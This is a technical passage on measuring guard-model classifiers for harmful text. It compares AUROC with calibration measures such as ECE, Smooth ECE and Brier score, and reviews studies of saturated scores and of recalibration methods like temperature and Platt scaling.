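AUROC and refinement loss both improve as a calibrated classifier's scores spread out, but they can disagree because refinement loss squares the differences between scores, which gives more weight to large ones. Suppose one calibrated classifier scores half of all texts 0.7 and half 0.3. Another gives 10% of texts a score of 1 and 10% a score of 0, always correctly, and gives the remaining 80% a score of 0.5. The first has the better AUROC (0.70 compared with 0.68), but the second has the better refinement loss (0.20 compared with 0.21).

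Refinement loss also does not depend on the order of a classifier's scores. The last classifier in the table of four ranks texts backwards and has an AUROC of 0.10. Its refinement loss is still 0.09, because relabelling could swap its two scores.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) explains the difference between ranking and calibration in terms of how an operator sets the threshold. It compares two models over all relative weightings of false alarms and misses. Model A ranks better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against model B's 0.67, but has a worse Brier score, 0.33 against 0.24.

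| How the operator sets the threshold | Expected loss, model A | Expected loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Computed from the costs, taking the scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Chosen so that the costs determine the share of texts flagged | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The Brier score corresponds to the second rule and AUROC to the third, which uses only the order of the scores. Model A is the better choice for an operator who is willing to ignore the score values, and model B for one who takes them at face value. Refinement loss corresponds to choosing the best threshold for each cost ratio, if higher scores always mean a higher rate of harm. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this bound unrealistic because an operator would need to know the actual rate of harm at every score.

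Their result is also relevant to a dispute about AUROC. The statistician David Hand objected that AUROC implicitly weights errors by a distribution of costs that depends on the classifier being tested, and Dimitriadis and colleagues repeat his criticism. Under the third rule, however, AUROC gives the expected loss for one fixed distribution of costs, in which all cost ratios are equally likely. Hand's objection is a strong reason not to use AUROC to predict losses for an operator who computes thresholds from costs, but a weak one if the operator sets a flagging rate.

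### The oracle objection

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, object that neither ECE nor Smooth ECE can distinguish an oracle from a constant guess. They study language models that call software tools, where a confidence estimator predicts whether a proposed call is correct. An oracle gives 1 to every correct call and 0 to every wrong one. If 70% of calls are correct, an estimator that always outputs 0.7 has zero calibration error, just as the oracle does, but it doesn't help decide which calls to run.

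An alternative metric, expected tool-calling utility, gives 1 point for running a correct call, 0 for running nothing, and a penalty for running a wrong call. The agent runs a call when its confidence exceeds a threshold set by the penalty, which is 0.9 for a penalty of 9 points. On 750 test queries with Llama 3.1 8B, two estimators both had a Smooth ECE of 0.032. One recalibrated the model's own confidence and had an average utility of 0.063 over all thresholds. The other also used text decoded from the model's intermediate layers and had an average utility of 0.104. Their Smooth ECE was about the noise floor for 750 evenly spread confidences, so calibration error could provide little further information about either estimator.

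Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a more general measure called EURO, for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle". When half of the outputs are correct, it is

$$\text{EURO}(u) = (1-u)\cdot\text{TPR} + u\cdot\text{TNR}$$

where u is the threshold implied by the costs, TPR is the share of correct outputs that score above it, and TNR is the share of wrong outputs that don't. An oracle gets 1 at every threshold, and an estimator that is always wrong gets 0. To apply EURO to a guard model, read "correct" as "harmful" and "score above u" as "get blocked". AUC-EURO is the average of EURO over all thresholds.

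The paper compares four estimators. The table gives the values they would have with unlimited data.

| Estimator | ECE | Smooth ECE | AUC-EURO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 if correct, 0.25 if wrong | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Random between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The second estimator is the worst by both calibration errors, although it separates correct from wrong outputs perfectly. It ranks just behind the oracle on AUC-EURO.

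The last column is closely related to existing measures. When half of the outputs are correct, integrating EURO over all thresholds gives exactly 1 minus the Brier score. The EURO curve is an upside-down Murphy curve, an older plot that shows the expected loss at each threshold and is among the graphics Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend. EURO adds a convenient scale and a way to compare estimators at the risk level an operator faces. For example, at a threshold of 0.9, the second and third estimators both reject everything and get 0.9.

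The objection matters in practice. In experiments on a tool-calling benchmark, averaged over six language models, recalibrating the models' own confidence gave a Smooth ECE of 0.02 and an AUC-EURO of 0.78. The best of the new estimators, which use the models' internal activations, had a worse Smooth ECE of 0.06 but a better AUC-EURO of 0.88. Recalibration reduced calibration error largely by moving scores close to the base rate.

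The objection also applies to some measures based on losses from decisions. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) introduces Calibration Decision Loss, the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the scores instead of a calibrated version of them. A constant guess equal to the prevalence is already calibrated, so its loss is zero. EURO penalises the constant guess because it compares every estimator with an oracle. For the classifier with scores of 0.99 and 0.6, Calibration Decision Loss is at least 0.4, since an operator who values only accuracy is right 50% of the time instead of 90%.

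### Showing both properties together

Chidambaram and Ge's calibration–sharpness diagram adds refinement to the reliability diagram. It has a band around the calibration curve, and the band's width at each confidence is the part of the loss that miscalibration doesn't explain. A second curve shows how common each confidence is. For their image classifier with constant confidence, the diagram has a very wide band at a single confidence level. With harm probabilities and the Brier score, the band's width at score f is μ(f)(1 − μ(f)), so an ordinary reliability diagram that also shows the density of the scores contains the same information, but less visibly.

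*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) modifies AUROC instead. Its confidence-weighted AUC draws texts with probability proportional to the classifier's confidence in its verdict, so pairs with two confident verdicts count most. This weighted score exceeds ordinary AUROC when the classifier is more confident on the pairs it ranks correctly.

The metric is presented as capturing information about calibration that AUROC can't, but it captures little. In the example with two kinds of text, it is 0.900 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and falls only to 0.891 for scores of 0.99 and 0.6. For scores of 0.99 and 0.01, which are clearly overconfident, it stays at 0.900 because every verdict has the same weight.

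Besides weighting, the paper introduces the Calibrated Size Ratio, which adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong verdicts and divides by the number of texts. The ratio is 1 for a calibrated classifier and 10 for the overconfident one, meaning that a calibrated classifier would need ten times as many texts to make the same errors at the same confidences. Martin-Maroto and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio together with a measure of how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

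### The case for separate numbers

A low Smooth ECE doesn't make a classifier useful, as the oracle objection points out. But this is a weaker reason to replace Smooth ECE, because the metric correctly measures the calibration of all four estimators. The estimator that assigns 0.75 to outputs that are always correct is badly underconfident, and anyone who requires 90% confidence will reject all of its correct outputs. AUROC measures ranking, which Smooth ECE does not, and is 1 for this estimator and 0.5 for the constant guess.

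A combined number also doesn't show whether ranking or calibration needs fixing. The classifier with scores of 0.99 and 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.219. So does a calibrated classifier that can only split texts into two equal groups, one 68% harmful and the other 32%. Adjusting the scores would fix the first classifier, but the second needs better information about the texts. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* makes the same point more generally, describing discrimination as the hard part and calibration as the fixable part.

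The measure reported beside Smooth ECE has to be one that a classifier can't score well on by giving every verdict the same confidence. Accuracy and F1 at a fixed threshold don't qualify, because constant confidence leaves both unchanged. Chidambaram and Ge's constant-confidence image classifier had a Smooth ECE well below the 2.60% from temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method. But its log loss rose from 0.65 to 1.45, while temperature scaling lowered log loss to 0.57.

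## Why ranking and calibration often improve together

When researchers compare many classifiers, the ones that rank better often have a lower ECE too, although a guard model can rank well and still be overconfident, as Lek and colleagues found with Qwen3Guard. Some of this agreement is arithmetic, because when a guard's scores are nearly all 0 or 1, its ECE and AUROC both depend on its error rate. Some of it may have common causes, since training can improve both ranking and calibration, and unfamiliar text can worsen both.

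### Scores of 0 and 1

Suppose a guard gives every text a score of exactly 0 or 1. Let m be its miss rate, a its false-positive rate and π the prevalence of harm. Every verdict has a confidence of 1, so average confidence exceeds accuracy by the share of wrong verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \pi m + (1-\pi)\,a$$

The ECE of the harm probability is the same, because each missed text scores 1 too low and each false alarm scores 1 too high.

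For AUROC, take a random harmful text and a random harmless one. The harmful text scores higher if the guard flags it and passes the harmless one. If the guard flags both or passes both, the tie counts as half a win. This gives

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-m)(1-a) + \tfrac12\big[(1-m)a + m(1-a)\big] = 1 - \tfrac12(m+a)$$

On balanced data π is ½, so ECE equals 1 − AUROC. A guard that misses 20% of harmful texts and flags 10% of harmless ones has an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.85. If the guard makes fewer errors, both figures improve, even though its scores still contain nothing beyond the verdict. This equality fails when the classes differ in size. With 2% of texts harmful, the same guard has an ECE of 0.10, while its AUROC is still 0.85.

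Smooth ECE has the same problem. It equals the error rate when computed on confidence. When computed on the harm probability, it is slightly lower than the error rate if the guard produces so many false positives and false negatives that their bell curves overlap.

### Safety-Flag

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark shows how close real models come to this extreme. It contains about 1,400 items, 198 to 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Six general-purpose language models all judge the same items, choosing between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag). The score comes from the probabilities of the two option tokens. ECE is computed with ten bins and compares confidence with accuracy.

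Hu measures ranking with AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. To compute it, one sorts the verdicts by confidence, finds the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and averages these rates. AURC measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, not harmful texts from harmless ones. It also falls when a model simply makes fewer errors.

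Hu then fitted a temperature to each model's scores on half the items and measured ECE on the other half. The last two columns of the table show averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Error rate | ECE | AURC | Best temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.048 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.082 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
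| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.096 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.403 | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.197 | 0.137 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.322 | 0.127 | 0.246 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.077 | 0.464 | 0.368 | 0.300 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

Qwen2.5-32B is the best on both ECE and AURC, and Llama-3.1-8B is the worst on both. OLMo-2-7B is the exception, with almost the lowest ECE but the second-worst AURC. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.66, calculated from the table rather than reported by Hu. This could be chance, since with six models a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation also depends heavily on which models are included. It rises to 1 without OLMo-2-7B and falls to 0.40 without Qwen2.5-32B, which Hu treats as only indicative because its runs mixed numerical precisions.

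AURC ranks the models in the same order as error rate does, so its correlation with ECE may reflect accuracy alone. Dividing each model's AURC by its error rate removes much of this effect. A random ordering gives a ratio of 1, and the six models' ratios, from top to bottom, are 0.35, 0.47, 0.47, 0.54, 0.76 and 0.65. OLMo is now the worst, and the correlation with ECE falls to about 0.4.

Saturation explains most of the link between ECE and accuracy. For the top three models, ECE is within 0.01 of the error rate. The next table compares the two on each benchmark, where the error rate is the average of the false-positive and miss rates.

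| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B, error rate | Qwen2.5-32B, ECE | OLMo-2-7B, error rate | OLMo-2-7B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.24 | 0.225 | 0.51 | 0.446 |
| XSTest | 0.14 | 0.135 | 0.13 | 0.116 |
| Ethics | 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.41 | 0.184 |
| WildGuard | 0.16 | 0.157 | 0.19 | 0.096 |
| Aegis | 0.15 | 0.137 | 0.31 | 0.039 |
| ToxiChat | 0.06 | 0.057 | 0.34 | 0.166 |
| ToxiGen | 0.12 | 0.117 | 0.37 | 0.156 |

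Qwen2.5-32B has an average confidence of about 0.99 although 14% of its verdicts are wrong, so measuring its ECE adds almost nothing to counting its errors. Its ECE is low because it is accurate, rather than because its probabilities are sensible. OLMo is wrong more than twice as often, but its ECE is low because its average confidence is only about 0.80. It also needs the smallest temperature correction of all the models.

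One of Hu's comparisons holds accuracy fixed by keeping each model's verdicts the same and changing only the measure of confidence. Replacing token probabilities with the confidence each model stated on a scale from 1 to 10 improved calibration but worsened ranking. ECE fell for all six models, for example from 0.195 to 0.086 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.127 to 0.040 for OLMo. AURC rose for all six, for example from 0.096 to 0.102 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.246 to 0.305 for OLMo.

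Hu also tested four guard models, leaving out the Ethics benchmark because the guards aren't designed to judge its items. ShieldGemma 9B had the highest ECE (0.178) and the highest AURC (0.174). Aegis 7B had the lowest ECE (0.076), and WildGuard 7B had the lowest AURC (0.069). Aegis was wrong on about 18% of items, more than twice its ECE, so its scores were far from saturated. This fits the 2024 audit by Liu and colleagues, who found the Aegis guards to be exceptions to the general overconfidence.

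### Saturated scores and strict thresholds

A guard with saturated scores can be accurate and still be of little use to an operator who tolerates few false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares two guards that judge text and images. GuardReasoner-VL-3B writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while ResponseGuard-2B gives a score in a single pass. The reasoning guard puts 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and it keeps only about a tenth of its recall when false positives are limited to 1% of harmless items.

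The loss results from tied scores. Suppose a guard gives every flagged item a score of 1 and has a false-positive rate of 10%. No threshold can separate the flagged items, so the only way to reduce the rate to 1% is to keep a random tenth of the flags, which also keeps only a tenth of the correct ones. The reported loss is what we would expect if the guard's false-positive rate were about 10% before any flags were dropped.

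Generating several chains of reasoning and averaging their verdicts would not help much. Resampling the chains changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images, so most items would still score 0 or 1.

ResponseGuard's scores are spread out enough to be useful for review. Referring the less confident half of its cases to someone else lowers the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. The two guards have almost the same F1 for harmful responses (77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for the reasoning guard), so F1 does not reveal the difference. Because the guards have different base models and training objectives, the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the saturation. Still, *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a similar pattern in safety and hallucination detection, where reasoning improved accuracy but could reduce recall at strict false-positive limits.

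### Training on a proper loss

Better training can also produce a real link between ranking and calibration. Developers usually train classifiers on cross-entropy, a proper loss, and lowering it can improve both calibration and refinement. It doesn't always improve both, because a classifier can lower the loss by separating texts better even if its calibration gets worse.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, identify when low loss does imply good calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its scores would lower a strictly proper loss, meaning one that only the true probability minimises. For example, if 60% of the texts scored 0.8 are harmful, changing that score to 0.6 lowers the loss. A neural network can't easily represent every relabelling, so they consider only gradual adjustments, in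 which the amount added to a score differs between two texts by no more than their scores do. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve. They prove that

$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{gap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}$$

where smCE is the smooth calibration error, not Smooth ECE.

Changing the earlier classifier's scores from 0.49 and 0.51 to 0 and 1 would eliminate the loss, but this adjustment is too abrupt. The best gradual adjustment changes them to 0.48 and 0.52, which lowers the squared loss from 0.2401 to 0.2304. The gap is 0.0097, just under twice the smCE of 0.0049.

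The guarantee is much weaker for Smooth ECE than for smCE. If no gradual adjustment lowers the squared loss by more than 0.0001, smCE is at most 0.01. Combined with the bounds that relate both measures to the distance to calibration, this only guarantees that Smooth ECE is at most 0.2.

Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that large networks tend to meet the condition. A few extra layers can represent a gradual adjustment, so training has probably already found any such adjustment that would noticeably lower the loss. They also prove that if training penalises complexity with weight λ, and adding an adjustment raises the complexity by at most 1, the trained classifier's smCE is at most √λ. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses the same kind of gap to analyse training that penalises large weights.

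Simpler models can fail the condition. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, each case has a single feature x. Negative cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and an equal number of positive cases are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression minimises a proper loss, but it can only fit an S-shaped curve, so it gives a case at x = 0.9 a probability of about 0.79 instead of 0.5. Its ECE is about 0.12, even with unlimited data. Its AUROC is still 0.875, the highest any classifier could achieve here, because a higher x never means a lower true probability.

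The loss also has to be low on new data. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was overconfident. Developers trained those classifiers until they fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so the loss on the training set no longer matched the loss on new images. Large language models train on most of their pretraining data only once, and the two losses stay close.

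### The best moment to stop training

Guard models are fine-tuned after pretraining, often with several passes through the same data, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* points out that this can bring overconfidence back. The paper tracks the two parts of the loss as a small image classifier trains and finds that they reach their lowest points at different times. Once the model separates the training examples well, it can keep lowering its training loss by making its scores more extreme. This makes it overconfident on new data, while its ability to separate the classes may still be improving.

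The paper makes this precise with a simple model in which positive and negative cases are equally common and follow two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. The classifier applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the features. Its expertise level, which determines how well it separates the classes, depends on the direction of the weights, while its confidence level depends on their size. The classifier is calibrated exactly when the two levels are equal. If e is the expertise level, the error rate is Φ(−e/2), and one can show that AUROC is Φ(e/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability. The table gives three invented stages of training.

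| Stage | Expertise | Confidence level | AUROC | Error rate | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 21% | 0.75 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 16% | 1 |
| Late | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.94 | 14% | 1.8 |

Ranking and calibration improve together between the early and middle stages of training. After that, ranking still improves, but the classifier becomes overconfident. Someone comparing partly trained versions of one classifier could therefore find a positive or a negative correlation between ranking and calibration, depending on which versions they saved.

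The paper's remedy is to refine first and calibrate afterwards. After each pass through the data, the developer fits a temperature on validation examples and measures the loss with that temperature applied. The developer then keeps the version with the lowest corrected loss. In experiments with image classifiers and with tabular datasets of at least 10,000 examples, this generally gave a lower final log loss than stopping at the lowest uncorrected loss and then fitting a temperature. On the tabular data, it often improved accuracy and AUROC as well. Results on smaller datasets were less clear.

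### Unfamiliar text, wrong labels and distillation

Unfamiliar text can lower ranking quality and raise calibration error at the same time, but it seems to affect ranking less. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, studied guards that return only a verdict. They trained a second model, the correctness model, to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is right. They used 13 safety and security datasets, holding out each one in turn for testing and training on the rest. They combined three guards with five kinds of correctness model that output probabilities, which gave 15 pairs to compare.

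The language model Phi-4, judging the verdicts of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, had both the highest AUROC (0.781) and the lowest binned ECE (0.206) of any pair. AUROC here is the chance that a right verdict gets a higher probability than a wrong one, so it measures the ranking of errors, not of harm. The ECE means that even the best correctness model's probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average, but its ranking was still useful. The guards were wrong on 33% to 44% of the pooled test examples. An operator who accepted only the verdicts with the highest probabilities could keep 24% to 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guard, with an error rate of at most 10%.

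Faulkner and colleagues also include a baseline that is always certain the guard is right. Its ECE equals the guard's error rate (0.307, 0.417 and 0.321 for the three guards), and its AUROC is 0.5. When AUROC measures the ranking of errors instead of harm, complete saturation fixes it at 0.5, however accurate the guard is. Saturation therefore can't link ECE to this AUROC in the way it links ECE to the AUROC for harm.

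Wrong labels make both measures look worse. If annotators mislabel a random fraction r of a balanced test set, the observed AUROC is

$$\tfrac12 + (1-2r)\,\big(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac12\big)$$

When r is 5%, a perfect guard with scores of 0 and 1 appears to have an AUROC of 0.95 and an ECE of 0.05. Across test sets, the two measures would therefore worsen together on the badly labelled ones, even if the guard performed equally well on all of them. Hu's comparison of the six models avoids this by using the same items for every model.

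A training method can also improve both ranking and calibration. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 523 image classifiers and compared pairs that differed only in whether they were trained with distillation, which trains one model to imitate the output of another. Distillation improved AUROC in almost every pair and usually improved binned ECE, more than any other training method examined. The improvements occurred even when the imitated model was much worse on both measures. This is the best evidence here that one change can improve both properties, though it comes from image classifiers, and AUROC in this study measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors.

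### Correlations with ranking and with accuracy

The table lists the rank correlations. All use some form of binned ECE, and the signs are set so that a positive number means ranking and calibration improve together. The figures for Hu and for Faulkner and colleagues are calculated from their published tables.

| Source | What is compared | Measure of ranking | ECE and ranking | ECE and accuracy |
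|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | 6 language models | AURC, errors | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Faulkner and colleagues | 15 guard and correctness-model pairs | AUROC, errors | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Lavi and colleagues | 21 calibration methods | AUROC, classes | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Galil and colleagues | 523 image classifiers | AUROC, errors | 0.44 | near 0 |

*Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) reports that ECE correlated much more strongly with accuracy than with ranking. The study applied 21 calibration methods, counting no adjustment as one of them, to the same boosted-tree classifiers on six tabular datasets. Most of these methods hardly change the order of the scores. Average AUROC ranged only from 0.79 to 0.82, which leaves little variation for ECE to correlate with. The study's "ECE" is also a variant that squares the gaps and uses bins of equal size. The low correlation of 0.22 between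 ECE and AUROC is therefore weak evidence that ranking and calibration are unrelated among classifiers in general.

The high figure for accuracy probably reflects calibration itself, because some calibration methods move scores across 0.5, which changes verdicts without changing the ranking. For example, recalibrating the previous section's classifier, whose scores are 0.99 and 0.6, greatly raises its accuracy but doesn't change its AUROC. A study that measures ranking by accuracy or F1 at a fixed threshold can therefore find a link between ranking and calibration that comes from calibration alone.

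For the image classifiers, the correlation between ranking and calibration depended on which models were compared. Across all 523, better ranking was only moderately correlated with better calibration. The correlation was 0.74 among 33 ResNet models but −0.76 among 28 XCiT models, so XCiT models that ranked better tended to be worse calibrated. Pooling guard models from several developers could hide similar differences.

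### Recalibrating before comparing

An evaluator can test whether saturation alone explains the correlation between ranking and calibration by recalibrating every model in the same way and comparing them again. Before recalibration, a model that is often wrong at nearly full confidence must have a high ECE. Recalibration can lower its confidence, so its error rate no longer determines its ECE. A correlation caused only by saturation should then disappear.

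Hu's results allow a rough version of this test, because temperature scaling leaves the verdicts and AURC unchanged. Over the six models, the correlation between ECE and AURC falls from 0.66 to 0.49 after scaling, but without Qwen2.5-32B it rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Neither change means much, because most of the scaled errors are too small to rank. Each is measured on about 700 items, and with that many, even a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would get a binned ECE of about 0.03 to 0.04. After scaling, five of the six models score between 0.035 and 0.051. Only Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.118, is clearly worse, and scaling can't correct its tendency to flag harmless items.

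A better test would need several thousand items and many more than six models. It should measure AUROC for harm and Smooth ECE for the harm probability, and use a recalibration method that can also correct a general tendency to flag too much or too little. The evaluator should fit the correction on one set of benchmarks and measure the error on others. If the fitting and test items come from the same source, a good correction brings every model's error close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate with ranking. With different sources, the test would show whether guards that rank well also stay calibrated on unfamiliar text.

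## Recalibration, rare harm and changing traffic

Recalibration adjusts a trained classifier's scores without retraining it. The common methods all change the log-odds (or logit) of harm, z = ln(f/(1 − f)).

| Method | New log-odds | Data needed | Can change verdicts at 0.5 | Creates ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z/T | labelled texts | no | no |
| Platt scaling | az + b | labelled texts | yes | no, if a > 0 |
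| Isotonic regression | a non-decreasing step function of z | many labelled texts | yes | yes |
| Contextual calibration | z − z₀ | a blank input | yes | no |
| Batch calibration | z − z₁ | unlabelled texts | yes | no |

Here z₀ is the log-odds the guard gives a blank input, and z₁ is the log-odds of its average score over a batch of texts.

### Methods that need labels

Temperature scaling has one parameter, T, and developers usually choose the value that minimises cross-entropy on labelled texts. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a verdict.

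Mattei and Loureiro also warn that fitting T on a small sample is risky. If the classifier labels every text in the sample correctly, cross-entropy keeps falling as T approaches 0, so the fitted scores all go to 0 or 1. A developer who fits T on a few dozen easy texts could therefore make an overconfident guard even more overconfident. To prevent this, they suggest not letting T fall below 1, or adding a small penalty.

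Platt scaling adds an offset, b, which raises or lowers the log-odds of every text by the same amount. With a = 1 and b = −2, a score of 0.88 becomes 0.5, so Platt scaling can change verdicts. Like temperature scaling, it keeps the order of the texts, so AUROC stays the same.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error on the labelled texts. On the ten invented texts in the first section, it gives A a score of 1, B, C and D a score of 2/3, E, F and G a score of 1/3, and the rest 0. This reduces ten different scores to four, and every text that scores like A now gets a 1, which means certainty, because of a single label. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) warns that isotonic regression tends to overfit in this way when labels are scarce.

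Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, measured the ties that isotonic regression creates on question-answering tasks. The average number of distinct confidence levels fell from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases only one level remained. An operator can only place a threshold between levels, so ties limit which false-positive rates the operator can choose.

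The best method depends on the shape of the error and the amount of data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized temperature scaling by showing that it works well on image classifiers. For one classifier with 100 classes, it cut 15-bin ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, found that isotonic regression worked better for a language model that extracts camera settings from search queries. Fitted on 22,500 labelled queries, isotonic regression cut binned ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, while temperature scaling cut it to 0.08.

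### A bias that no temperature can correct

Suppose a classifier overestimates the log-odds of harm by 2 for every text. The table shows the scores for three equally common kinds of text, before and after fitting each method on unlimited data.

| Actual rate of harm | Original score | Best temperature (T = 1.7) | Platt scaling (a = 1, b = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
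| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0 |

The texts in the first row need a lower score, which requires a temperature above 1. Those in the other rows also need lower scores, but their scores are already below 0.5, so lowering them requires a temperature below 1. The best compromise temperature improves cross-entropy but slightly worsens ECE. Platt scaling removes the error completely by subtracting the 2.

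Shen proves a related limit for confidence. If a model is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time, its ECE after temperature scaling is still greater than 0.5 minus its accuracy. In one of Shen's tests, a small Gemma model answered 25.5% of science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature lowered the ECE to 0.262, close to the lower limit of 0.245 for temperature scaling, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

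The same reasoning applies to the texts a guard flags at a threshold of 0.5. Their scores stay above 0.5 at any temperature, so if only 10% of the flagged texts are harmful, their average score will be at least 0.4 too high.

### Methods that need no labels

Contextual calibration uses the model's response to an input with no content to estimate the offset. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced it for language models that classify text from a few examples in the prompt. If the model gives "positive" a higher probability than "negative" when asked for the sentiment of "N/A", the method treats this as bias and shifts the scores so that the two labels get equal probabilities for "N/A".

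This makes sense for sentiment, since "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, but less sense for a guard model, which should give a blank prompt a low score. WildGuard gives it one, so contextual calibration adds 5.3 to the log-odds of every text, raising a score of 0.1 to 0.96. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes another problem, with tasks that compare two texts. If both are "N/A", a model that classifies whether one implies the other may reasonably output yes, because they are identical.

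Batch calibration replaces the blank input with real, unlabelled texts. A text with the batch's average score gets a new score of 0.5, which is reasonable if about half of the batch is harmful. But in traffic where the average score is 0.01, the method would raise an ordinary harmless text from 0.01 to 0.5.

### What recalibration did for guard models

Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration on the guard models in their audit. They fitted each guard's temperature on the 450 prompts in XSTest and then used it on all the other datasets. The published averages for prompts include XSTest, which makes temperature scaling look better than it should, and the two datasets with only harmful prompts. The table gives the averages without these three datasets. All figures are 15-bin ECEs for confidence, before and after the correction.

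| Guard model | Temperature, six datasets without XSTest | Contextual, all seven datasets | Contextual, five datasets with safe and unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 29.8% → 29.1% | 28.5% → 25.8% | 19.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 24.7% → 24.0% | 22.9% → 20.0% | 20.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.5% → 16.9% | 16.1% → 15.4% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.6% → 23.5% | 22.7% → 21.7% | 19.7% → 15.2% |
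| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.5% → 23.5% | 22.0% → 21.8% | 15.5% → 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 16.0% → 15.6% | 14.4% → 24.1% | 18.1% → 33.7% |

On prompts, a temperature fitted on another dataset made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it improved the average across seven datasets for five of the six guards. But on the five datasets that contain both classes, it helped only two guards. One of them, Aegis-Guard-Defensive, gives a blank prompt a 71% probability of harm, so it has a bias that the method can correct.

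Temperature scaling did somewhat better on chatbots' answers, where it lowered average ECE for eight of nine guards, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The exception was MD-Judge, whose ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. MD-Judge was not overconfident before scaling, so a temperature that softens its scores should make its calibration worse.

Batch calibration often increased calibration error on datasets that were far from balanced. On ToxicChat, where 13% of prompts are toxic, it raised the ECE of Aegis-Guard-Permissive from 8.2% to 27.9%. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%.

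Liu and colleagues then fitted temperatures for the three Llama Guard versions on 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training set and tested them on its test prompts. ECE fell from 28.6% to 19.9% for Llama Guard, from 26.8% to 19.9% for Llama Guard 2 and from 20.5% to 16.4% for Llama Guard 3. The temperatures fitted on XSTest, a larger sample from a different source, had lowered ECE by at most 2.6 points.

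The remaining error is large, perhaps for two reasons. Liu and colleagues capped the temperature at 5, although some of the general-purpose models in Hu's Safety-Flag comparison needed temperatures of up to 9. On these prompts the three guards also missed 35% to 61% of the harmful texts but flagged only 2% to 4% of the harmless ones, and no temperature can correct this bias toward labelling texts harmless.

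### The routing study

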